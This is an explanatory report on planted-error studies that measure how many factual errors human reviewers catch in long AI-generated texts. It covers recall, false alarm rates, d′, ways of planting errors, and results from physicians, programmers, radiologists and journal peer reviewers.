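# How many planted factual errors do human reviewers catch in long AI-generated texts?

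## What does a planted-error study measure?

A planted-error study measures how well reviewers find mistakes in a text. Researchers put a known number of errors into a document, give it to people who don't know where the errors are, and count how many they flag. Researchers have tested peer reviewers at medical journals and programmers who check code this way. The method now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they write long reports in which some statements are false. The usual safeguard is a person who reads the report before anyone relies on it.

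Suppose a model writes a forty-page report and a team of reviewers finds 30 errors in it. The team did very well if the report held 32 errors, but missed two thirds of them if it held 90. The reviewers can't tell which from their list, because it contains only the errors they noticed. More reviewers would find more errors, and the overlap between their lists can support an estimate of the total, but only under assumptions about how hard the unseen errors are to find.

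*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal drafting, contrasts checking a newly generated document with the software-assisted searches that lawyers run over a fixed set of documents. Because the set is finite, lawyers can work out what share of the relevant documents they found. The paper concludes that statistical methods do not apply to a newly generated document, which has no comparable total to measure against. That seems too strong, because researchers who plant 40 errors in a document can work out what share of those 40 reviewers catch, though not what share of any other errors.

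Errors that somebody has already found are a poor substitute for planted ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested reviewers on both kinds of bug in model-written code. The bugs that an earlier rater had caught were typically easier for people to spot than the planted ones. A catch rate measured on already-found errors overstates how well reviewers do, because it leaves out the hardest errors, which nobody found.

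### Claims, errors and the answer key

A claim is one statement that someone can check and find true or false. "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost four million pounds" contains two claims, and a reviewer can be right about one and wrong about the other.

"Hallucination", the common word for a false claim in a model's output, has two senses, which *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) separates as faithfulness and factuality. A claim is unfaithful if the model's source does not support it, and nonfactual if it is false about the world. If a summary of a company's annual report adds the chief executive's correct birthplace from somewhere else, that claim is true but unfaithful. If the summary copies a wrong figure from the report, that claim is faithful but false. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*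 (2026) notes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. The choice also changes the reviewer's job, because checking faithfulness means comparing the text with its source, while checking factuality may mean searching other sources.

A planted error is one that researchers put into the text on purpose, so they know where it is and what is wrong. A natural error is one that the model or author made without being asked to. Most texts used in these studies also contain natural errors, a problem discussed below.

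The other way to get an answer key is to use a gold standard, meaning human labels that researchers treat as the truth when they score a model or an automatic detector. Labellers have to find these errors themselves and can miss some, whereas researchers already know where planted errors are. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) observes that a model loses marks for finding a real error that the labels leave out.

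Suppose researchers add 40 false claims to a report with 400 correct ones, and a reviewer flags 24 of the false claims. Her recall, also called the catch rate, is 24/40, or 60%, and her miss rate is 40%. The prevalence of errors, the share of all claims that are false, is 40/440, or about 9%.

*Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing, describes a planted-error study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three accepted articles and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the weakest of the three articles, a recall of 29%. The researchers could calculate recall because they knew how many errors they had planted. People wrote the articles, so the result is weak evidence of how many errors reviewers catch in AI text.

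### Why recall needs a false alarm rate beside it

A reviewer who underlines every sentence in the report has a recall of 100%, but her marks don't help anyone find the errors. We can detect this problem from the false alarm rate, the share of correct claims that a reviewer wrongly flags, which is also 100% in her case.

Less extreme versions of this reviewer are common, and some are AI models. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built clinical notes with one fact missing or wrong and asked AI judges to flag the faulty ones. One judge flagged 42% of the notes that had a fact missing, but it also flagged 32% of the notes with nothing wrong, so the 42% alone overstates how well it detected missing facts.

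Precision is the share of flagged claims that are errors. If the reviewer in the small case has a false alarm rate of 2%, she flags 8 of the 400 correct claims along with the 24 errors she catches, so her precision is 24 out of 32, or 75%. Precision depends on how common errors are in the text as well as on the reviewer. If the text had only 4 errors among 400 correct claims, she would, at the same rates, catch 2.4 errors and raise 8 false alarms on average, and her precision would fall to about 23%.

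There is also a practical difficulty. Planting gives researchers the recall almost for free, but it gives them neither the precision nor the false alarm rate, because the rest of the text may not be clean. When a reviewer flags something outside the planted set, she may have raised a false alarm or found a natural error, and somebody has to go and check which. (The 400 "correct" claims in the small case are correct only if someone verified them.)

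In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and made 512 comments, while the worst caught 30 and made 125. Most of the 512 comments therefore concerned something other than a planted error, and he did not measure how many were right. He writes, "Recall is now measurable; precision is not." The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, which may explain part of their lead.

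A study can measure both precision and recall, but it needs separate data for each. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. People checked all 316 of the tool's flags on 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, the researchers had to run a separate test with 90 planted mistakes, of which the tool found 60.0%.

### Telling errors apart, and being suspicious

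Suppose a second reviewer reads the report from the small case and catches 32 of the 40 errors, a recall of 80%. He also flags 32 correct claims, a false alarm rate of 8%. Is he better than the first reviewer at telling errors from correct claims, or does he just flag more claims?

Signal detection theory, used in psychology and engineering to study decisions based on noisy information, can help answer this question. In this theory, every claim raises some suspicion in the reviewer. False claims raise more on average, but the two ranges overlap because some false claims look plausible and some true ones look odd. The reviewer flags any claim that raises more suspicion than her decision threshold. A flagged error is a hit, an unflagged error is a miss, and a flagged correct claim is a false alarm.

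Her results then depend on how far apart the two ranges lie, which is her ability to tell errors from correct claims, and on where she sets the threshold. If she lowers the threshold, hits and false alarms both increase, but her ability doesn't change.

The standard measure of the ability is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who flags errors and correct claims at the same rate has a d′ of zero. The criterion c measures the reviewer's threshold for flagging a claim. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, and a higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to flag.

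| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors flagged, of 40 | 24 | 32 |
| Correct claims flagged, of 400 | 8 | 32 |
| Recall (hit rate) | 60% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 8% |
| Precision | 75% | 50% |
| d′ | 2.31 | 2.25 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.28 |

For the first reviewer, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(2%) is −2.05, which gives a d′ of about 2.31. For the second, the values are 0.84 and −1.41, which give about 2.25. With only 40 errors, each d′ has a standard error of around a quarter, so the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The second reviewer flags statements more readily but is no better at telling errors from correct statements. If he had caught 80% while keeping false alarms at 2%, his d′ would have been about 2.90, which would have shown greater skill.

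Greater suspicion can still be useful. The second reviewer caught eight errors that the first missed, but also flagged 24 more correct claims that someone would have to recheck. In a drug-dosing guide, that extra checking is well worth it. But if a study reports only that the catch rate rose from 60% to 80%, readers can't tell whether training, a warning or a new tool made reviewers better at distinguishing errors from correct claims or just more likely to flag any claim.

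Fox and colleagues have a clean example, again with an AI judge. They ran it on 300 clinical texts that physicians had labelled, 156 with an error and 144 without, using two prompts that were identical except that one also asked the judge to check for completeness. With that request, detection rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, and false alarms rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. At a matched false alarm rate of 10%, the two versions detected the same share of errors to three decimal places. Something similar appears to hold for chatbots that refuse dangerous requests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two formulas to refusals instead of flags, and its title gives the result.

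d′ has limits of its own. The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for true and false claims, which one pair of rates cannot confirm. It also breaks down at the edges, because z of 0% or 100% is infinite, and a careful reviewer may well raise no false alarms at all. The usual repair adds half a count to the hits and to the false alarms, and one to each total. A reviewer with 24 hits out of 40 and no false alarms in 400 then gets a d′ of about 3.3, a number that owes a good deal to the repair.

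### Three tasks that share one name

"Reviewers caught 60% of the errors" can describe quite different work.

In the first kind of study, the reviewer marks the false span, the particular words that are wrong. This is the most demanding version, and researchers must decide how closely a mark has to match the error, which can affect the results considerably. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries. Their agreement on one set, scored from 0 to 1 by combining precision and recall, was 0.20 under the stricter of two scoring rules and 0.34 under the looser one. On another set, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, marked 298 spans, while the first person marked 144. It recovered more of that person's marks than the second person did, and the paper attributes the high recall to over-marking.

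Planted-error studies can also use free-form reviews, but the criteria for matching a review to a planted error are looser. McAleese and colleagues had reviewers attach comments to quoted pieces of code, and other raters then judged whether each review had caught the planted bug. Reviews that made more claims were more likely to catch it, but longer reviews by AI critics were also more likely to contain invented bugs. Litvak used a language model to do the matching and spot-checked a few cases.

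In other studies, reviewers judge only whether the whole text is faulty or sound, so they can correctly call a text faulty for the wrong reason. Fox and colleagues also tested one of their detectors on notes from commercial AI scribes in which a panel had verified that a fact was missing. The detector named that fact in three quarters of the notes it flagged. The other flagged notes would count as catches in a whole-text study, but as misses in a study where reviewers had to locate the error.

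Length distorts whole-text verdicts as well. If a reviewer catches only 20% of individual errors, and each catch is assumed for simplicity to be independent, she will find at least one error in 89% of texts that contain ten, and so correctly call those texts faulty. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If she wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, she will flag at least one in 87% of error-free texts that contain a hundred claims. On long documents, almost any reviewer can have a high whole-text catch rate, so the rate indicates very little about how many errors remain after the review.

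Omissions, though, lead researchers to assess the whole text. A missing fact is not a claim, so there is no span to mark and no obvious count of "correct non-omissions" from which to compute a false alarm rate. Fox and colleagues dealt with this by comparing notes that lacked a fact with complete versions of the same notes. Litvak planted some of his errors by deletion, and the seven errors that no system caught were all deletions.

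Correction is the task closest to ordinary work. Someone receives a draft, fixes it and sends it on, and researchers then check whether the error survived. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a case in which the error was natural rather than planted. An AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the passage, and the least experienced one left it in. This 83% catch rate is very uncertain because it comes from six people and one error, and the error was a conspicuous kind.

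A flag is also better evidence that a reviewer noticed an error than the error's disappearance from the draft. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians correct apparent factual discrepancies, but also turn paragraphs into lists, move material between headings and cut repetition. Someone who deletes a false sentence only because the note is too long has not caught the error, and would leave in a false sentence that was short and well placed. Reviewers also sometimes notice a small inaccuracy and decide that it is not worth correcting. A span-marking study would count that as a catch, while a correction study would count it as a miss.

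## How are errors planted, and do they resemble real ones?

Researchers plant errors because natural ones are hard to collect. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a test for hallucination detectors, explains that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to label. In *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts checked 1,161 real peer reviews from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, against the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers.

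Real errors become even scarcer as models improve. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of AI systems that turn business problems into mathematical ones, left out some of the strongest commercial models because they would have made too few errors to study.

### Building the answer key

The base text should contain as few errors as possible before any are planted. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on errors planted in machine learning papers. It used only papers that a major conference had accepted, to reduce the risk of penalising a model for finding a real error, though accepted papers can still contain some. It also used recent papers, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. Human reviewers with a search engine may similarly find the unaltered paper online. A new AI-written report avoids this problem, but no one has reviewed it, so the researchers have to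 check every claim themselves. For a report with 400 claims, this step probably takes the most work.

Next, researchers choose which claims to alter. Litvak listed 62 kinds of error that occur in psychology papers and spread his 100 errors evenly across them. Xi and colleagues started from each paper's main claims and had a language model edit passages until a claim no longer held. Their errors are therefore all serious, so a high catch rate wouldn't show that reviewers also notice minor errors, such as a wrong date in a footnote.

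The alteration itself can be a different name, number, date or cause, a statement turned into its opposite, or a citation to a source that doesn't exist. How hard the error is to spot depends mostly on what the reviewer needs to know. Suppose the original report says, correctly, "The bridge opened in 1932, two years late, because a flood had destroyed its eastern pier." Here are four ways to alter it, from obvious to subtle:

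| Change | Altered sentence | What a reviewer needs to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | The bridge opened in 1932, two years **early**, because a flood had destroyed its eastern pier. | Only this sentence, which makes no sense |
| Name | The bridge opened in 1932, two years late, because a flood had destroyed its **western** pier. | A later page about rebuilding the eastern pier |
| Number | The bridge opened in 1932, **three** years late, because a flood had destroyed its eastern pier. | The planned opening date, from another source |
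| Cause | The bridge opened in 1932, two years late, because **a strike had halted work on** its eastern pier. | A history of the construction |

Someone then has to confirm that each altered claim is false and that reviewers could find this out. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), who work for the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei, describe software they wrote to alter words in its articles. They checked the 1,100 altered cases in their test set by hand and found 30 that contained no error. In one, the software had replaced "the Americas" with "North America" in a list of regions where a company does business, and the sentence was still true. A reviewer who correctly left that sentence alone would be scored as having missed an error.

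Another 75 cases were obvious from the wording alone, such as a financial period that ran "from April to April". Others were very obscure. One article gave a vaccine statistic as 31% instead of the original 24%, which even a well-informed reader would struggle to notice. If reviewers can't look up such a figure, their recall on it doesn't measure how carefully they read.

Researchers also have to decide how many errors to plant and where. More errors give a more precise catch rate. If a reviewer's true recall is 60%, a test with 10 errors has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and a test with 40 has one of about 8. But most reports don't have an error in every paragraph, and reviewers who notice that many may become more suspicious. Errors should be placed at random, because if the subtle ones all come at the end, researchers can't tell whether reviewers missed them because of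 subtlety or fatigue. If the text repeats a fact, researchers have to change every mention. For this reason, when Iwamoto and colleagues replaced a word, they replaced it everywhere it appeared in the article.

An unaltered control copy is useful too. Iwamoto and colleagues included 100 cases with no replacements. With a long report, researchers can give the original version to a separate group of reviewers and check whatever those reviewers flag.

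Instructions also affect how many errors reviewers catch. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to identify planted flaws in 13 papers when researchers asked for a general review, but did better when they asked it to look for errors. People may well respond the same way. Reviewers who know the text contains planted errors are probably more alert than they would be at work, so their recall is closer to a best case.

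Researchers should define what counts as a catch before they see any results, because the matching rule strongly affects the score. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) scored each person's marks on AI outputs against the combined marks of the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.07 when marks had to have identical boundaries and 0.75 when any mark lying wholly inside a longer marked passage counted as a match.

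### Planted bugs in ChatGPT's code

The study by McAleese and colleagues shows these choices in practice. It concerns short pieces of code and models from 2024, so it is indirect evidence about long reports. But the researchers planted the errors in real ChatGPT answers, and the reviewers were experienced people OpenAI paid to do this kind of work.

Contractors edited each answer to introduce a subtle bug. In the paper's example, a user wants a function that makes n separate lists, and ChatGPT's answer contains the expression `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but creates one inner list with n references to it, so a change to one "list" changes them all. Contractors then wrote an explanation of each bug as if they had caught it in code review, and these explanations became the answer key.

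To stop contractors from planting bugs that were too easy to find, the researchers gave them an AI critic, a model that comments on problems in code. They asked contractors to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This is a fairly weak filter, since a bug the critic found in two of three attempts would pass, and the researchers did not strictly enforce it. Even so, they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to spot.

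Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered Python code without AI help. They reported a median of five years' experience with the language and took a median of about 50 minutes per item. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline items, though they declined only 4%. Raters then read the explanation of the bug and scored from 1 to 7 whether each review had caught it, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the review. They agreed with each other much more on this question than on whether a review was comprehensive, probably because they knew exactly which bug to look for.

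The human reviewers caught substantially fewer planted bugs than either of the AI critics, ordinary ChatGPT and a specially trained model called CriticGPT. The paper shows the human catch rate only as a bar in a chart, without the number. McAleese and colleagues read some of the human reviews to find out why people did worse. They thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. The next was gaps in knowledge, for instance about a particular Python library, and the last was that some bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers didn't test these impressions separately.

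The first reason complicates the comparison, because people who make few comments may have missed the bug, or may have doubted the line and decided not to mention it. The human reviews also contained far fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs than the AI reviews. So some of the gap may exist because people needed to be surer before reporting a problem, but we can't tell how much, since the study doesn't compare people and AI critics at the same false alarm rate.

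The researchers also say that some people would surely beat the models, and that they tested the contractors OpenAI normally used. The AI result is now out of date. OpenAI later wrote on its alignment blog that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. The company has since built code reviewers that can run code and see the whole project. The human result is less likely to be out of date, because it depends on the reviewers and the bugs.

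### Are planted errors harder or easier than natural ones?

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs are "quite different" from the errors models make unprompted. The main objection to planted-error studies in general is that a 60% catch rate on planted errors may be a poor guide to the catch rate on real ones.

The paper's one direct comparison of planted and natural bugs used natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught. Human reviewers wrote comprehensive reviews more often for answers with these natural bugs than for answers with planted ones. Raters judged the planted bugs more severe on average.

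This doesn't show that planted errors are generally harder to find than natural ones, because errors that reviewers have already found tend to be the easier ones. Suppose a report contains 100 natural errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each reviewer catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The first reviewer finds 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones, so her recall is 50%.

The researchers then use the 50 errors they know about to test a second reviewer who is exactly as good as the first. He catches 32 of the 40 easy errors and 2 of the 10 hard ones, for a recall of 68% (34 of 50). If the researchers had instead planted 50 easy and 50 hard errors, he would have caught 50% of them. The planted errors would therefore look harder than the natural ones, even though the full set of natural errors, including those nobody found, was equally difficult.

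This selection effect could explain some or all of the difference that McAleese and colleagues found. The check against the AI critic may also explain some of it, since it removed bugs that were too easy. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

Iwamoto and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction, though they tested an AI model, not people. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words in newspaper text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 52.0% on planted errors and 16.9% on 147 real errors that Nikkei had corrected in print. The researchers kept only real errors that they could fix by replacing words, so complicated errors that span whole phrases don't explain the gap. They suggest that the real errors required more background knowledge and were less tidy than the planted ones.

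Selection may also affect how hard the real errors are to catch. A newspaper's staff normally check an article before it appears, so every error in the real set had got past them, and they had presumably already corrected the easy ones. Known natural errors can therefore be easier or harder to catch than planted ones, depending on who looked at the text first and what happened to the errors they found.

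An edit can also make an error too easy to catch, because the rest of the text still fits the original fact. One of the Nikkei articles described a company that had 306 stores in 2015 and 693 in 2019, and the software changed "increased" to "decreased". A reader can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about the company. GPT-5.4 did best on errors that the surrounding text revealed in this way. When a model makes a false claim on its own, its later sentences may well be consistent with that claim, so there may be nothing nearby to contradict it.

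The style of the edit can also be a clue. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI peer review, used a language model to insert contradictions into papers. The researchers worried that these might read unnaturally, so they had people rate 50 of them. Ratings were lower for flow between sentences. The researchers point out that a contradiction may interrupt a passage even if a person writes it, so better prose wouldn't fully solve the problem.

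Researchers also don't usually plant certain kinds of natural error. According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from the real hallucinations of translation software, which include translations with no connection to the original. *OptArgus* found that a single AI output may contain several errors that interact, whereas a planted-error study normally uses one isolated mistake.

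Planted and natural errors also differ in their mix of types. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) collected long AI-written descriptions of images, so it is closer to long AI text than most of these studies. The natural set had 8 errors about the scene and 1 about the camera, such as its angle. The researchers deliberately filled these gaps in the planted set, which had 86 scene errors and 92 camera errors. This allows recall on camera errors to be measured, but an average over the whole planted set would give them far more weight than they have in practice.

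### Making planted errors more realistic

One remedy is to copy the errors that people have had to correct. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted 234 corrections that Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023:

| Type of error | Example of a correction | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a person, place or organisation | Washington State, should be Oregon | 57 |
| Wrong characters with the same sound | A surname written with the wrong Japanese characters | 23 |
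| Related word | Sales, should be operating profit | 18 |
| Opposite | Employment rate, should be unemployment rate | 14 |
| Other word | Proposed a budget, should be plans to propose | 9 |
| Number of the same length | 30 million yen, should be 35 million | 29 |
| Date | June 2020, should be June 2021 | 24 |
| Number of digits | 2 tons, should be 20,000 tons | 15 |
| Unit or period | Per barrel, should be per gallon | 11 |
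| Grammar | A garbled date | 4 |
| Whole phrase | Imposed sanctions on one firm, should be criticised another | 30 |

About 85% of the corrections concern a word or a number, so software can imitate many of them with simple replacement rules. For dates, the researchers' software picked another year within five years of the original to keep the result plausible. For names, a language model suggested substitutes, and the software kept those of the same type, such as one country for another. The software produced many substitutes that meant the same as the original word, and a further filter removed about 20% of the generated data. The researchers left out related words because swapping them often failed to make the text false.

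This list describes mistakes by people, but AI models make different ones. Iwamoto and colleagues applied the same categories to 620 hallucinated answers from two existing collections. Only one answer had the wrong characters, the wrong number of digits or the wrong unit, whereas these three types made up 21% of the newspaper corrections. The AI answers more often had a plausible substitute of the same kind, such as one former Japanese prime minister for another, or a wrong number with the right number of digits. The comparison is rough because the collections contain answers to questions, not articles, and researchers deliberately induced the hallucinations in one of them. But it suggests that a study of AI reports should take its error types from corrected AI reports.

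Researchers can also test whether their edits leave traces. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, and larger models did better. A classifier can succeed either by noticing a superficial sign of editing or by finding the bug. Small models are bad at finding subtle bugs but should be able to learn a superficial sign if there is one, so their difficulty suggests that the edits left no obvious trace.

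Sometimes there are too few natural errors for a good comparison. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared planted fake citations with ones that had appeared in real documents on title length, number of authors and year. It found no significant difference for six of the nine types. But it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type, and the researchers say the result doesn't show that the two sets are equivalent.

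Because the concern is what human reviewers notice, a study can also ask people to tell artificial errors from real ones. *Wronging a Right* (2018), a study of grammatical errors, did this for three ways of generating errors. For each, it mixed 50 sentences containing artificial errors with 50 containing real ones and asked a person to pick out the artificial ones. With the most recognisable method, the person was right 81% of the time when calling a sentence artificial, but identified only 26% of the artificial sentences. A planted-error study could run the same check on factual errors before recruiting reviewers, and drop the edits that people recognise as artificial.

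Researchers can also plant errors by changing the source material instead of the text. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) used a system that writes answers from a list of arguments. The researchers took error-free answers and removed one argument from the list, which left a claim in the answer unsupported. They also added arguments that the answer didn't mention, which created omissions. Because the model's wording doesn't change, there is no shift in style for a reviewer to notice. The method works only for faithfulness to the source, because changing the list doesn't affect whether a claim is true about the world.

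None of these methods makes the mix of planted errors match the mix in real documents. Litvak wanted to weight his results by how common each kind of error is in psychology papers, but nobody knows how common they are. Researchers can at least report recall separately for each type, so that readers can apply the results to the errors they expect. Separate figures also matter for estimating how many errors remain. On a second set of altered news articles, GPT-5.4 scored 70% on wrong numbers of digits and 34% on wrong dates, so a test with more of the former would have given it a much higher overall score.

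A study needs enough errors of each type to report a separate catch rate for each. Litvak's 100 errors cover 62 kinds, an average of fewer than two per kind, so a study of that size would have to group them into a few broad types to show which ones reviewers miss.

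## How many planted errors do reviewers catch?

Reviewers in planted-error studies have caught from about 25% to about 95% of the errors. Rates were lowest among people doing an ordinary job, such as reviewing a manuscript or replying to a patient, and highest among radiologists asked to find mistakes in short reports. None of these people were reading a long AI-written report. The closest evidence comes from short AI drafts and code written by an AI agent.

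### Physicians replying to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. They recruited 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers asked the physicians to review and edit the drafts, then checked whether each error remained in the reply the physician "sent".

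According to PcMED Project's published digest *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, so they caught about a third. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one addressed all four.

*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, a report in the trade magazine Medical Economics, describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and one gave outdated advice about Covid-19 vaccines. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment. Only five of the 20 physicians caught that error.

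Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, which is at most nine people per draft. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. A record of edits is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the facts in a draft.

Physicians may have noticed some of the errors they left in. For example, a physician could have seen the misspelled medication but left it because the patient would understand it. This explanation is much less plausible in the case of the child with ketoacidosis. The study was also a simulation, so no patient's health depended on the replies, and some physicians may have taken less care than they would at work.

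Some evidence on longer AI drafts involves natural errors rather than planted ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a study of AI-generated summaries of hospital stays. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI summaries, and the senior physicians who then reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. The residents may have let more errors through, or the AI drafts may have contained more errors initially. Nobody knows how many errors there were, so the share that residents caught can't be calculated.

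### Programmers checking an AI agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study than the one by McAleese and colleagues, measured how many planted bugs people catch. In it, 36 people wrote short Python programs with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself and edits the files directly. Each person had six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements.

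The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee the code was correct. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied with the result.

People easily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%).

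One task shows why these defects were hard to find. Participants asked the agent for a program that adds up a member's charges, and the planted defect made the program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the problem at once, because the balance should be zero.

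In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the required automatic checks, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning an existing example. In 40 cases they tested a specific risk, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Even then, five times people looked at the evidence without realising what it meant, and four times they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

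Participants recognised 30 defects through these targeted tests and fixed two more by other routes. Counting every defect they noticed raises the catch rate from 39% to 45% (32 of 71).

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three programs had performed. One participant, who had failed a task they thought had gone well, said this suggested "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. The first-round figure is probably closer to everyday work, where people rarely learn so quickly that they missed something. Practice may also explain part of the improvement. Participants made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but more of the later checks led them to recognise the defect.

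A recent failure may also make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

The results depended heavily on the particular defects. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in the hardest task, a difference the researchers hadn't noticed when they piloted the study. With a different set of defects, the overall rate could easily have been 20% or 60%.

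### Radiologists looking for errors

Reviewers catch a much larger share of errors when finding them is the whole task. Gertz and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, collected 200 reports on X-rays and other scans and inserted 150 errors into 100 of them. Six radiologists then looked for the errors. The two senior radiologists caught 89.3% on average. The two attending physicians averaged 80.0%, as did the two residents. The best reader caught 94.7%.

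This task was easier than checking a long AI report for several reasons. Half the documents contained an error, so readers had good reason to stay suspicious. The documents were also short, and the fastest reader spent an average of 25 seconds on each. The errors included confusions of left and right, as well as spelling mistakes, which aren't false claims and can be spotted without knowing anything about the patient.

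*RadMatch* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for radiology reports, gives a better idea of how readers respond to different numbers of errors. Two radiologists from a group of four read each report and logged the errors they found, without knowing how many the researchers had planted.

| Errors planted in the report | Average errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
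| 5–7 | 4.2 |

If we take the middle of each range, the radiologists logged about 87%, 77% and 70% as many errors as the researchers had planted. The ranges are too wide to confirm the apparent decline. If most reports in the 1–2 group had two errors, for example, the first figure would be closer to 65%. Some of the logged errors may also not have been planted ones, so these figures aren't strictly catch rates.

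The first row shows that the radiologists rarely raised false alarms. They logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, so they didn't reach these totals by flagging everything.

The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations they logged to be insignificant. A similar disagreement about which errors matter may explain some of the misses in the study by Biro and colleagues.

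Some studies report accuracy instead of a catch rate. Accuracy counts both the errors people catch and the correct items they accept. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 people judged 120 short items each and got 84% of them right. If half the items contained a hallucination, the catch rate could be anywhere from 69% to 100%, depending on whether people's mistakes were misses or false alarms.

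The same caution applies to two second-hand figures for medical students and trainees. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites 55% accuracy at detecting AI hallucinations, falling to 44.2% in complex cases. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites 56%, even after training, from work by Waldock and colleagues. These figures may reflect poor detection, but we can't interpret them without knowing how many items were false. If only one item in five were false, someone who accepted everything would score 80% and catch no errors.

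### Peer reviewers reading whole manuscripts

Scientific manuscripts are closer in length to a long AI report than anything above, and reviewers of manuscripts miss most planted errors. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight (25%). According to *The Peer Review Process*, a history of the practice, nobody found more than five.

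The *BMJ* experiment described at the start of the report was larger, and the nine major errors in each paper were errors of method. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers caught 29% of these errors in the first paper, 30% in the second and 33% in the third. Some reviewers received training between papers, but it had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

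These studies count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, so some of the misses are probably errors they noticed but didn't report. For example, a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw early may recommend rejection without listing the other errors. But this doesn't seem to explain most of the misses, because reviewers who didn't reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified the error caught most often, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

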